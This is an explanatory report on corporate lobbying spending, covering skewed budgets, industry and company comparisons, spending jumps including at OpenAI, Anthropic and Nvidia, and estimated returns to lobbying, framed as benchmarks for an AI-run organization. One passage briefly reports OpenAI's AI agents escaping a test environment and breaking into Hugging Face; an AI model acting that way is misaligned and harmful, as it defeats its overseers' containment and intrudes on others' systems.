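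The average is a poor guide to what a normal company spends. Among companies that lobbied, Lincoln found mean spending of about $1.92 million a year, nearly five times the median of about $0.40 million. In the older sample of Kerr and colleagues, the mean was $475,000 and the median $164,000.

Suppose ten companies spend $50,000, $80,000, $100,000, $150,000, $180,000, $220,000, $400,000, $700,000, $1.5 million and $6.62 million on lobbying in a year. The mean is $1 million and the median is $200,000. Eight of the ten spend less than the mean. An eleventh company that spent $900,000 would be below the mean even though it outspent eight of the other ten. If the largest company left the original group, the mean would drop to about $376,000, and the same $900,000 would be more than twice the mean.

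The choice between mean and median matters just as much when judging how unusual a real company's spending is. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of about $8.4 million a year. That is over four times the mean in Lincoln's sample and about 21 times the median. Neither comparison is fair, because Lincoln's data end in 2015 and cover companies in every industry.

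The same companies also tend to have the largest budgets year after year. General Electric was among Lincoln's top ten in all 18 years, and companies that were already lobbying in 1998 accounted for 69 percent of the spending in 2015. A peer group of large lobbying companies will therefore consist mostly of companies that have lobbied for many years.

### The European Union

European lobbying budgets are skewed too. Dellis and Sondermann (2017) studied private companies in the EU Transparency Register. Lincoln reports their finding that these companies spent €265,000 on average, but that 70 percent spent less than €100,000.

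Given these two numbers, the median must be below €100,000, so the mean is at least 2.65 times the median. Even if every company in the lower 70 percent had spent almost €100,000, the other 30 percent would have had to average about €650,000 to produce the overall mean, so they account for at least 74 percent of the spending.

The amounts themselves are not comparable with the American ones. Lincoln's companies are all publicly traded and mostly large, while the EU register is open to companies of any size. The EU register also lists costs in bands, so any average depends on where researchers assume companies fall within each band. The €100,000 cutoff is less affected because it is also the edge of a band in the current register.

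## How much does lobbying differ between industries?

Makers of drugs and other health products spent $457.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, 15 percent more than in 2024, according to OpenSecrets' *Drug companies involved in TrumpRx boosted lobbying by 23%*. They spent over $131 million in the first quarter of 2026. The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space* reported that, by mid-2025, the industry had outspent every other industry in all but one quarter since 2010. In the second quarter of 2025 it spent $105.4 million, 38 percent more than the electronics industry, which ranked second.

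That lead implies that electronics spent about $76 million in the quarter, or roughly $305 million a year at that pace. The table compares this estimate with the latest totals for other industries. The companies and most of the associations come from a ranking of the 50 largest spenders of 2025 by Legis1, which compiles lobbying filings.

| Industry | Federal lobbying | Period | Large corporate spenders | Leading association |
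|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and health products | $457 million | 2025 | Amgen, Pfizer, Genentech | PhRMA |
| Electronics and software | About $305 million | 2025, extrapolated from one quarter | Apple, Microsoft, Oracle | None in the top 50 |
| Securities and investment | $195 million | 2025 | None in the top 50 | None in the top 50 |
| Insurance | About $172 million | 2025, period uncertain | UnitedHealth | AHIP |
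| Oil and gas | $153 million | 2024 | Occidental, Koch | American Petroleum Institute |
| Electric utilities | About $150 million | 2025, projected in November | Southern, NextEra | Edison Electric Institute |
| Defense | $63.5 million | 2025, four contractors only | Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics, RTX, Boeing | None in the top 50 |

The oil and gas total comes from Jonas's *Oil and gas lobbying reached $38 million in early 2025*, and the utilities projection comes from Bloomberg Government's *US Utility Lobbying Jumps 14% Amid AI Boom, Clean Energy Turmoil* (2025). The insurance figure is the least reliable because it is secondhand, taken from Cameron Academy's *Inside the $172 Million Push*. The defense row leaves out smaller contractors, but even the whole defense sector spent less than energy and natural resources in the first half of 2025, according to Inside Climate News.

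Neither the table nor Legis1's top 50 includes any banks. The entries closest to banking are the Electronic Payments Coalition, at $14.1 million, and Visa, at $12.9 million. In an older study that Lincoln summarizes, Lambert studied 239 banks from 2008 to 2012 and found that they spent an average of about $1.5 million on lobbying, with a median of about $400,000.

The ranking of industries also depends on how broadly they are defined. Finance, insurance and real estate together spent $711 million in 2025, well above the drugmakers' total, although insurance and securities each spent far less than drugmakers. Drugmakers, hospitals and other health services together spent $868 million, more than the finance, insurance and real estate group.

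### The five big technology companies

Newer technology companies are usually compared with Meta, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft. The table's 2024 spending figures for these five come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The 2025 figures come from 9to5Mac's *Apple spent $10 million on U.S. lobbying in 2025*, which combined Apple's Senate filings with a Bloomberg ranking of the others. The last column gives Legis1's totals for 2025.

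| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, Legis1's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.2 million | $26.2 million | $30.0 million |
| Amazon | $17.6 million | $17.7 million | $18.8 million |
| Google | $12.1 million | $13.1 million | $17.0 million |
| Apple | $7.7 million | $10.0 million | $14.0 million |
| Microsoft | $9.5 million | $9.3 million | $12.9 million |

Legis1's totals are between 6 and 40 percent higher, probably because they count outside firms' fees twice. Amazon, which used only six outside firms, has the smallest gap. Legis1's figures can therefore be compared with one another, but not with figures from other sources.

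By Legis1's count, these five companies spent $92.7 million in 2025 and the five biggest drugmakers spent $73.8 million. The drug industry's lead therefore comes from having many companies with large budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026), or about a third as much as Microsoft.

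Fortune (2026) reported that Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter, about $900,000 less than a year earlier, and that Alphabet spent $4.13 million, about $400,000 more than a year earlier.

### How the ranking changes with company size

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, so its $26.2 million of lobbying came to 13 cents per $1,000 of sales. In 2024 it spent $24.2 million on lobbying and had revenue of $164.5 billion, which comes to nearly 15 cents per $1,000. Its lobbying spending therefore grew by 8 percent but fell by 11 percent relative to sales.

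The next table uses Legis1's figures to compare Meta with one large company from each of four other industries. Meta's intensity by these figures is 15 cents. The third column shows the sales at which each company's intensity would equal Meta's. A company whose actual sales are lower lobbies more intensively than Meta.

| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Sales needed to match Meta's intensity | Intensity compared with Meta's |
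|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (technology) | $30.0 million | $201 billion (actual sales) | 15 cents per $1,000 |
| Lockheed Martin (defense) | $17.5 million | $117 billion | Higher |
| UnitedHealth (insurance) | $14.8 million | $99 billion | Lower, at most 6 cents |
| Eli Lilly (drugs) | $13.5 million | $90 billion | Higher |
| Occidental (oil and gas) | $12.8 million | $86 billion | Higher |

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, is well past its threshold. The seven biggest insurers took in almost $1.7 trillion in 2025, according to Health Care Uncovered's *2025*, or about $243 billion each on average. Lockheed is almost certainly below its threshold. Its Pentagon contracts averaged about $63 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and it would need nearly as much again from other customers to reach the threshold. Lilly and Occidental are also below their thresholds.

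Meta therefore drops from first in dollars to fourth in intensity. But the two companies with the lowest intensity, Meta and UnitedHealth, also have the largest sales. If lobbying rises more slowly than sales, as Lincoln's estimates suggest, very large companies will have low intensity in any industry. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of industry from that of size.

### Why some industries lobby more than others

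Regulation is the most obvious explanation, and the drug industry is the clearest case. A 2022 law lets Medicare, the public health program for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some drugs. OpenSecrets reports that Bristol Myers Squibb raised its lobbying spending by 84 percent in 2025, to more than $10 million, as its blood thinner Eliquis faced a 56 percent Medicare discount. AstraZeneca, facing a 68 percent cut on a diabetes drug, raised its spending by more than 55 percent. Both companies were also negotiating for exemptions from new import tariffs, so the timing does not show which threat mattered more.

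Lincoln estimated that events affecting a whole industry in a given year accounted for 2 percent of the variation in companies' yearly lobbying growth, and that the other 98 percent was specific to individual companies. But he used only five broad industry groups, one of which puts drugmakers together with every other manufacturer, so a threat to drugmakers alone would mostly count as company-specific. His estimate also measures growth, so it would miss an industry that spends heavily every year. Of the 17 drugmakers in TrumpRx, a White House program for selling drugs at lower prices, 15 increased their lobbying in 2025, which looks like a response to a problem they shared.

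Having the government as a customer also gives a company a reason to lobby, but it is a poor guide to how much the company will spend. Hartung and Semler, in *Profits of War*, count $771 billion in Pentagon contracts for five companies from 2020 to 2024, of which Lockheed received $313 billion. The Pentagon accounted for $521 billion of the $808 billion in federal contracts in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Yet the defense industry is far from the biggest spender on lobbying. UnitedHealth's insurance arm gets over 77 percent of its revenue from government, according to Health Care Uncovered, but the group has the lowest lobbying intensity of the five companies compared above.

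Market concentration affects how much each company gains from a successful lobbying campaign. If a rule change is worth $10 million to an industry and costs $1 million to win, a company with 40 percent of the market would gain $4 million and could profitably pay for the whole campaign. A company with 2 percent would gain only $200,000 and would rather let someone else pay. One would therefore expect individual companies to lobby more in industries with a few dominant firms.

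Hill, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants and Effects of Corporate Lobbying*, found that listed US companies from 1998 to 2011 lobbied more if they were larger, had more investment opportunities or were in more concentrated industries. Companies lobbied less if they had more cash flow, more debt or more elected politicians likely to represent their interests in Washington. Each association controls for the other factors, but this does not prove that concentration causes lobbying. Two companies of equal size can still have different expected lobbying budgets if their industries differ in concentration.

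Companies in less concentrated industries can share the cost of lobbying through an association. In a 2012 paper on trade policy, Bombardini and Trebbi found that companies in industries with many competitors and similar products tended to lobby together, while those in concentrated industries with distinctive products more often lobbied alone. A maker of a distinctive product can ask for a tariff on that product alone, but a seller of a standard good gains little unless the tariff also covers its rivals' imports.

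Many companies lobby both directly and through trade associations. Williams, a natural gas company, lists the share of its association dues that paid for lobbying in *2025 Trade Dues Attributable to Lobbying Activities* (2026). These payments included $176,400 through the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, $135,000 through the Business Roundtable and $49,907 through the American Petroleum Institute. The 15 largest add up to about $704,000. Few companies publish such lists, so an observer usually can't add this money to a company's own lobbying total.

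Companies also join and leave trade associations. Pfizer, AbbVie and GSK have left the Biotechnology Innovation Organization in recent years, and the association's lobbying spending fell by nearly 58 percent in four years, to $5.6 million. If a departing member spends its former dues on its own lobbyists, its reported budget will rise even if it lobbies no more than before. A company's own spending does not always fall when it rejoins an association. AstraZeneca sharply increased its spending in the same year that it rejoined PhRMA.

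### How much companies in one industry differ

Lobbying budgets vary widely even within an industry. Kang collected data on 559 companies and associations in the energy sector for 2007 and 2008. Lincoln reports that their mean spending was about $1.09 million and their median $160,000. The top tenth accounted for 76.1 percent of the total.

Those figures imply total spending of about $608 million. The 56 organizations in the top tenth spent an average of about $8.3 million each, nearly 29 times the average of about $290,000 for the other 503. The median in Lambert's bank sample was only 2.5 times the median in Kang's energy sample. The two samples cover different years, and Kang's includes associations, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large contrast. A company's lobbying spending can depend far more on its position within its industry than on which industry it is in.

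Lobbying spending is skewed in other industries too, though by different amounts. In Lincoln's data, mean spending was 2.2 times the median in services and 6.2 times the median in manufacturing. A company that spends three times its industry's median would therefore be above the mean in services but below half the mean in manufacturing.

### Which industry definition to use

A peer group works best when its members are regulated by the same agencies and affected by the same laws. Broad sectors don't meet this standard. Oil companies and electric utilities both belong to "energy", but an average of the two would hide opposite trends. Oil and gas spending on lobbying fell from $44 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $38 million a year later, while utilities were on track for a 14 percent increase over 2025.

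Narrow groups, however, can contain too few companies. Only a handful sell to the Pentagon on Lockheed's scale, and one unusual budget among them would shift any average. A reasonable compromise is to start with the narrowest industry that shares a regulator or a main customer, and widen it only until there are enough companies of similar size. Given the spread in Kang's data, matching on size should take priority over a perfect industry match.

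Companies that operate in several industries are hard to classify. Lincoln groups conglomerates with manufacturers, so General Electric, the biggest spender in his sample, affects the baseline for companies that only manufacture. Apple's 2025 filings covered app stores, semiconductor manufacturing, health technology and immigration. The filings do not divide spending by issue, so nobody can split Apple's $10 million among those interests and compare each part with the right peers.

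One workaround is to calculate the benchmark from the company's sales in each industry. Suppose a company has $8 billion in retail sales and $2 billion in defense sales, and that typical retailers spend 5 cents on lobbying per $1,000 of sales and typical defense contractors spend 25 cents. The expected lobbying budget is $400,000 for retail and $500,000 for defense, or $900,000 in total. An observer who treated the whole company as a retailer would expect $500,000 and might flag ordinary spending, while one who treated it as a defense contractor would expect $2.5 million and could miss a budget twice the normal size. The calculation is rough because it assumes that lobbying rises in proportion to sales and that the two businesses do not share lobbyists.

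Leaving out subsidiaries can cause a bigger error. The drugmaker Roche spent $11.4 million on lobbying in 2025, but $10.4 million of it was reported under the name of its subsidiary Genentech, so a search for Roche alone would miss about 91 percent of the spending. An observer needs to combine the subsidiaries' reports with the parent company's before choosing its peers.

The natural peers of an AI-run organization are the other organizations in its industry. An AI-run insurer, for example, has the same regulators and customers as other insurers, even if its software resembles that of a technology company. If it also has a large stake in rules about AI, technology companies of similar size can serve as a second comparison group. If its spending looks ordinary next to one group but unusual next to the other, the issues listed in its filings can help show which comparison fits better.

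## How large are ordinary jumps in lobbying spending?

US federal lobbying grew by about 14 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's own spending more than quadrupled. Both increases have ordinary but different explanations. Lobbying rises across the economy when the federal government takes up many issues at once. It can also rise among companies affected by a single issue, or at one company that is building a lobbying operation. To judge a jump in an AI-run organization's spending, an observer needs to know how large each kind of increase usually is.

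### The 2025 surge

Tariffs and a large tax-and-spending bill drove much of the increase in 2025. Bloomberg Government counted 42 percent more filings on trade than in 2024 and 20 percent more on taxation. Filings on manufacturing rose by 18 percent and those on defense by 14 percent. Among the government offices named in filings, the Office of the US Trade Representative, the Vice President's office and the National Economic Council had the largest increases. An AI-run organization that first contacted the trade representative in 2025 would have been acting like many other organizations.

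These percentages are based on the number of filings, not dollars spent. A report that mentions tariffs in one line adds as much to the trade count as a report entirely about tariffs. A company can therefore add to a surge in the trade count without spending more than it did the year before.

The extra money was also spread unevenly among lobbying firms. According to Bloomberg Government, lobbying revenue grew by 15 percent at the law firm Akin and by more than 350 percent, to over $88 million, at Ballard Partners, which has close ties to the Trump administration. Ballard's increase of about $68 million equals roughly a ninth of the national increase, although some of its clients may have come from other lobbying firms.

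Total lobbying spending can grow much faster than the average company's budget. In Kerr and colleagues' sample, spending nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006 as the number of companies lobbying rose by 77 percent. The average company lobbied on 20 percent fewer issues and spent 37 percent more on each, so its budget rose by only about 10 percent (0.80 × 1.37 = 1.10). Newcomers with small budgets probably held that average down. Still, a 14 percent rise in the national total does not mean a typical company spent 14 percent more.

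An earlier surge came in 2009 and 2010, when Congress was working on health care reform and the Dodd-Frank Act. Inflation-adjusted lobbying spending by the listed companies in Lincoln's sample roughly tripled between 1998 and 2015, peaking in 2010 and then leveling off. Yearly totals cannot show how spending moved around the votes, but they suggest that a surge can leave spending at a higher level afterwards, perhaps because agencies then spend years writing rules under the new laws. A company's budget therefore may not fall back as soon as a bill passes.

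### Budget years and election years

State budgets are useful for studying jumps because legislatures pass them on a fixed schedule. De Figueiredo found that lobbying rises 25 to 43 percent in budget years, which shows how large a routine increase can be. *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying* shows the pattern in individual states. Oregon and Wisconsin pass a budget every second year, and lobbying there rises in budget years and drops in between. In New York, which passes a budget every year, lobbying grows without these drops.

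Business groups cause most of these swings, even though their spending varies less from year to year than that of any other kind of group. Because business accounts for 86 percent of spending in the states with detailed records, a 10 percent rise in business spending raises the total there by 8.6 percent. All other groups combined would have to raise their spending by 61 percent to have the same effect.

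De Figueiredo found that lobbying of state legislatures falls slightly in election years, even though legislators then want achievements to show voters. This casts some doubt on a common explanation for the AI industry's recent spending, which The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) linked partly to the approaching midterms. Congress may differ from state legislatures, but Kerr and colleagues found that companies lobbied on much the same federal issues in election years as in other years.

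### Who lobbied when the visa cap fell

A surge in lobbying on a single issue can leave most companies unaffected. A well-documented case involves the H-1B visa, which lets US employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. In 1998 and 2000, Congress passed laws that raised the yearly limit on new visas from 65,000 to 195,000. The limit fell back to 65,000 when the increase expired in 2004.

Congress had set the expiry date years earlier, so companies' lobbying in 2004 could not have caused the drop. This makes cause and effect easier to separate than in most studies of new legislation, where lobbyists often influence the timing.

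Kerr and colleagues followed 171 companies with many patents from 2001 to 2006. They estimated each company's dependence on H-1B visas by the number of applications it filed to hire foreign workers and, separately, by the share of its patents whose inventors had Chinese or Indian names. They used names because more than half of H-1B workers came from China or India. The share of companies lobbying on skilled immigration doubled from 6 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2004, or from about 10 companies to about 20.

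About half of the companies lobbying on the issue in 2004 had not lobbied on it in 2003, but all ten of these newcomers had lobbied on something else that year. Some overlap is expected, because about 70 percent of the sample lobbied at some point between 2001 and 2006. But if past lobbying made no difference, the chance that all ten would come from that 70 percent would be only about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰).

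The pattern also held when Kerr and colleagues grouped companies by their dependence on the visas. Companies that had not lobbied from 2001 to 2003 almost never took up the issue later, even if they relied heavily on foreign workers. Some companies that already lobbied took it up despite having little need for the visas. In the larger sample of 3,260 companies, only Nike began lobbying on skilled immigration in 2004–2006 after three years without any lobbying. Kerr and colleagues see this as further evidence that starting to lobby is costly.

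Companies that depended more on the visas were also more likely to lobby on immigration after the limit fell. A company that was 10 percent more dependent was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more likely to do so, which implies a difference of 2 to 3 points for a company twice as dependent as another. That difference is substantial because only 12 percent of companies were lobbying on the issue.

To check whether these companies were lobbying more on everything, the study repeated the test for the 20 most common issues. Only immigration and product safety showed a statistically significant change. The study treats the product safety result as spurious, and chance alone would produce about one false positive in 20 such tests. Companies that depended on the visas also did not become more likely to lobby overall. The event changed what companies lobbied about, so an observer would have seen the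 change more clearly in their issue codes than in whether they lobbied.

Companies had known the expiry date since 2000, but few acted early. In 2003 they used less than half of the available visas, and their earlier campaigns to raise the limit had succeeded quickly. Their lobbying rose once the limit started to restrict hiring and was still elevated in 2006. Anyone looking for the cause of a jump should therefore check when a rule began to affect the company, which may be years after Congress passed it.

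### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia expanded

OpenAI and Anthropic are run by people, and both have built up their lobbying very quickly. The table shows each company's reported spending, including payments to outside firms, and the change from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Change | Anthropic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $260,000 | | | |
| Q1 2024 | $340,000 | +31% | $100,000 | |
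| Q2 2024 | $480,000 | +41% | $150,000 | +50% |
| Q3 2024 | $430,000 | −10% | $220,000 | +47% |
| Q4 2024 | $510,000 | +19% | $250,000 | +14% |
| Q1 2025 | $560,000 | +10% | $360,000 | +44% |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | +11% | $920,000 | +156% |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | +48% | $1,010,000 | +10% |
| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | −3% | $840,000 | −17% |
| Q1 2026 | $1,020,000 | +15% | $1,560,000 | +86% |
| Q2 2026 | $1,200,000 | +18% | $1,970,000 | +26% |
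| Q3 2026 | $1,530,000 | +28% | $2,110,000 | +7% |

Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from Legilist, which republishes Senate filings. OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous web page. These figures add up to the yearly totals that Bloomberg Government reported, and the one for the third quarter of 2025 matches Legis1. OpenAI's figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. The remaining figures come from The Next Web and Infobae.

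OpenAI's median quarterly increase was 18 percent and Anthropic's was 35 percent. In a typical quarter, each company's spending grew by a larger percentage than national lobbying did in all of 2025. Because this growth was uneven, comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, or using four-quarter totals, is less likely to exaggerate a sudden change than comparing consecutive quarters. For example, Anthropic's 86 percent jump in early 2026 followed a 17 percent fall.

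Press reports differ on OpenAI's lobbying spending in the first half of 2025 because its for-profit company and nonprofit parent both lobbied. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) lists $560,000 for the company in the first quarter and $620,000 in the second, plus $150,000 for the parent in the second. The half-year total is $1.18 million without the parent, as in the table, and $1.33 million with it.

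PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. That fits the $1.18 million figure. The article's comparison year, 2022, must be a mistake for 2025, because OpenAI registered to lobby only in late 2023.

Published growth rates for Anthropic differ too. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reported that Anthropic's spending grew 511 percent between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, from $180,000 to $1.1 million. Anthropic's own filings show a 740 percent increase, from $100,000 to $840,000. Double counting of outside firms' fees probably explains the difference.

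Percentages also make growth from a small budget look dramatic. Anthropic spent $1.2 million more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, an increase of 333 percent. The same $1.2 million would have raised Meta's spending by about 15 percent.

Hiring explains part of Anthropic's increase. According to Legis1, the company had four in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed seven. Total spending per in-house lobbyist fell slightly, from about $250,000 to $220,000, so the budget grew roughly in line with the team.

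Events in Washington also explain some of the growth. Axios connected Anthropic's record lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 with export controls that the Commerce Department placed on its models in June. The controls may have added to the company's lobbying, but they cannot have started the increase, because the much larger jump came in the first quarter and the second quarter was already two-thirds over when June began.

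The timing fits better for OpenAI's 28 percent increase in the third quarter of 2026. In July, the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reports that OpenAI's lobbying that quarter covered cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. At least one human-run company therefore appears to have lobbied more after a safety failure, and an AI-run organization that did the same would be following that precedent.

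Nvidia, an established company, increased its lobbying spending just as sharply. Infobae reports that it rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, a ninefold increase. The lower 2025 figure of $4.9 million would make it a seven- to eightfold increase. According to Exame (2026), Nvidia then reported $1.25 million for the second quarter of 2026 and $2.15 million for the third, when it lobbied on subjects including export controls, competition policy and quantum computing.

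Spending rose 72 percent between those two quarters, but Infobae reported a rise of 53.5 percent. Counting about $430,000 in outside fees twice in each quarter would produce the lower figure, which supports the earlier inference that double counting inflated Nvidia's published totals.

All three companies either started with larger lobbying budgets than the newcomers Kerr and colleagues studied or grew faster than they did. The median budget of those newcomers leveled off at about $200,000, while OpenAI spent $1.76 million in its first full year of reporting. But these three companies attract attention partly because their growth is unusual. They show that a company run by people can multiply its lobbying spending within two years, but not how often this happens.

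### Can shared events explain one company's jump?

Lincoln's estimate that 98 percent of the variation in companies' lobbying growth is firm-specific seems to leave little room for shared events. He took companies that lobbied two years in a row and modeled the growth in their spending as

growth = constant + industry-year effect + residual

The industry-year effect is the same for every company in a broad industry in a given year, so it captures the average effect of anything that happened to the industry, including economy-wide events. The residual is the rest of the company's growth. The variance of the residuals, a measure of how widely they spread, was 98 percent of the variance of growth.

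Chance could account for much of the other 2 percent. Lincoln used five industries over 17 years, which makes 85 groups, and the averages of that many groups would differ a little even if the observations were grouped at random. With the roughly 6,000 observations his sample implies, random groups would appear to explain more than 1 percent of the variance, and he mentions no correction for this. Knowing that lobbying surged across an industry therefore helps very little in predicting how much one company's spending changed.

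Shared events can still be important, because the residual includes each company's own reaction to them. Suppose a new rule leads 6 of an industry's 100 companies to double their lobbying, while the other 94 change nothing. Average growth is 6 percent, so the industry-year effect is 6 points and each of the six companies has a residual of 94 points. A single event caused all the growth, but Lincoln's method would classify 94 percent of the resulting variation as firm-specific. Similarly, the fall in the visa cap applied to every employer but led only about 6 percent of the companies studied to take up the issue.

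Shared events matter more for an industry's total than for a single company's spending, because companies' separate increases and decreases partly cancel out in the total. Suppose growth rates typically vary by 50 percentage points and shared events account for 2 percent of the variance. Those events would then move a company's growth by about 7 points, and its own circumstances would move it by about 49. Across 400 companies of equal size, the individual movements would average out to about 2.5 points, while the shared 7 points would remain. A surge that is obvious in the national total can therefore be almost invisible in any one company's figures.

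Lincoln emphasizes that companies differ greatly in size, so decisions by a few big spenders can move the total. If spending were so concentrated that the industry behaved like 25 equal companies, changes in individual companies' spending would shift the total by about 10 points, more than the shared events would.

A shared event convincingly explains one company's jump in lobbying spending only if other companies with as much at stake also spent more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had a large stake in AI rules, but between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending rose by 333 percent and OpenAI's by 82 percent, while Meta's fell by about 11 percent. The general debate over AI policy therefore cannot alone explain why Anthropic's spending grew so much faster. Anthropic's larger lobbying team and its particular disputes with the government are more promising explanations.

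## How large are the measured returns to lobbying?

Published estimates of what a company gets back for a dollar of lobbying range from less than $3 to more than $200, and a similar calculation for campaign contributions gives about $6,000. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things as the benefit. Some ordinary companies have saved at least $200 in tax per dollar spent on lobbying, so an AI-run organization that saved $200 million after spending $1 million would be within the range for ordinary companies, even though its return would look suspicious.

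### The 2004 tax holiday

The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave US multinational companies one chance to bring foreign profits home and pay tax on only 15 percent of them. At the normal corporate rate of 35 percent, this meant they owed at most 5.25 percent of the money they brought home. According to a University of Kansas press release, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009), 843 companies brought home more than $312 billion.

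Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, used this tax holiday to calculate a return on lobbying. Outsiders usually cannot see what a tax break saves a particular company, because tax returns are confidential. But the holiday lasted only one tax year and involved such large sums that companies generally disclosed them in their audited accounts. The researchers found 476 listed companies with usable figures, which together had brought home $298 billion. They collected lobbying data by hand from the Senate database, the Federal Election Commission and annual reports, and identified 93 companies that had lobbied for the lower rate.

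A blog post that quotes the paper at length, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), gives the totals for those 93 companies. They brought home $208 billion, saved $62.5 billion in tax and spent $282.7 million on lobbying:

$62.5 billion / $282.7 million = $221 per dollar

Subtracting the dollar spent leaves $220, a 22,000 percent return. The average company in the group spent about $3 million and saved about $672 million. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion.

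The researchers could not isolate the cost of this one campaign from lobbying reports. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do firms lobby?*) that they instead counted all the tax lobbying the companies did in the period. Their estimate of the cost is therefore too high, and their estimate of the return is, if anything, too low.

The savings figure probably errs the other way, overstating the return. It equals about 30 percent of the money the 93 companies brought home, which is almost exactly the difference between the two tax rates, so it seems to have been calculated as if they would otherwise have brought home the same money and paid the full 35 percent. Some would more likely have left the money abroad, and several even borrowed to take part.

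The other 383 companies also got the low rate, though they had not lobbied for it. They brought home about $90 billion and, at the same rate of saving, kept about $27 billion. A company's gain depended on how much foreign profit it had. Pfizer alone brought home $37 billion, about an eighth of the total for all companies.

The $220 is an average return, the total benefit divided by the total cost. The marginal return, the gain from one more dollar, can be far lower. Once the law had passed, another dollar of lobbying by Eli Lilly would have added nothing to its savings. Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) estimated in *Return on Political Investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* that additional spending was associated with a gain of only about $32 per dollar.

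Mazza also said that nobody knows whether a 22,000 percent return is normal. In 2009, companies lobbied for a second tax holiday in that year's stimulus package and did not get it, so a return calculated from that campaign alone would make lobbying look like a waste of money.

### Lobbying and effective tax rates

*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) uses several years of data on all US companies that publish financial statements, which avoids the problem of choosing one successful campaign. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year had lower effective tax rates, the share of profit paid in tax, the next year. For the average company that lobbied, a 1 percent increase in spending was associated with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

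Suppose a company earns $100 million before tax and spends $400,000 a year on lobbying, about the median in Lincoln's sample. Spending 1 percent more on lobbying would cost it $4,000 and cut its tax bill by between $500,000 and $1.6 million. That is a marginal return of $125 to $400 per dollar, before subtracting the cost.

An effect that large can hold only for tiny changes in lobbying. At the same pace, 10 percent more lobbying would lower the tax rate by 5 to 16 points, and doubling the budget would lower it by 50 to 160 points, although the full federal rate was only 35 percent. Companies do double their lobbying budgets and still owe tax. Either the effect shrinks very quickly as lobbying increases or the published figure is too high, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

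Comparing this year's lobbying with next year's tax rate ensures that the lobbying came first, but it does not rule out a shared cause. A company planning a large investment might lobby more this year and pay less tax next year because the investment carries deductions. The estimate also describes only companies that already lobby, so it cannot predict what a company that starts lobbying would gain.

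*Lobbying and Taxes* also describes the benefits to individual companies as considerable but the cost to the government as modest. The cost may be modest because few companies lobby.

### Small changes in the odds of valuable policies

The savings from the tax holiday came from a law that passed, but most proposals fail. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) tracked every energy policy proposed in the 2007–2008 Congress, whether or not it passed, except those in spending bills. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, which were spread over 445 bills.

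Kang tracked individual policies because a policy can become law after the bill that first contained it fails. For example, an energy bill that would have extended a tax credit for solar power failed, but Congress later included the extension in the 2008 bailout of the financial industry. A researcher who followed only the first bill would have recorded a defeat for the solar industry.

Kang then grouped 42 large companies and associations into four coalitions, for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewable energy. Congress enacted 22.9 percent of the policies that all four lobbied on and 0.6 percent of all others. This gap may overstate the effect of lobbying, because coalitions have little reason to spend money on a proposal that is unlikely to pass.

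To separate the two explanations, Kang built a model in which each coalition decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend. If only one coalition lobbies, and it supports the policy, the chance of enactment is

p = (π + βs^γ) / (1 + βs^γ)

Here π is the probability of enactment without lobbying, s is the amount spent, and β measures how effective the spending is. The exponent γ is less than 1, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Kang estimated β at 0.00000673 and γ at 0.2885. For a policy that would otherwise have no chance, spending $66,000 raises the probability of enactment by 0.017 percentage points. Spending $3 million, about 45 times as much, raises it by 0.050 points, about three times as much.

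Lobbying against a policy is more effective than lobbying for it in this model. Spending $3 million against a policy that would otherwise certainly pass lowers its chance by 1.2 percentage points. One reason may be that supporters have to get a proposal through every stage, from committee to the president's signature, while opponents need to stop it at only one. Kang warns that the asymmetry may disappear with a different formula.

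Lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.415. The average return, after subtracting the cost, ranged from 137 percent for renewable energy to 152 percent for oil and gas. Lobbying could be profitable despite its tiny effect because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition.

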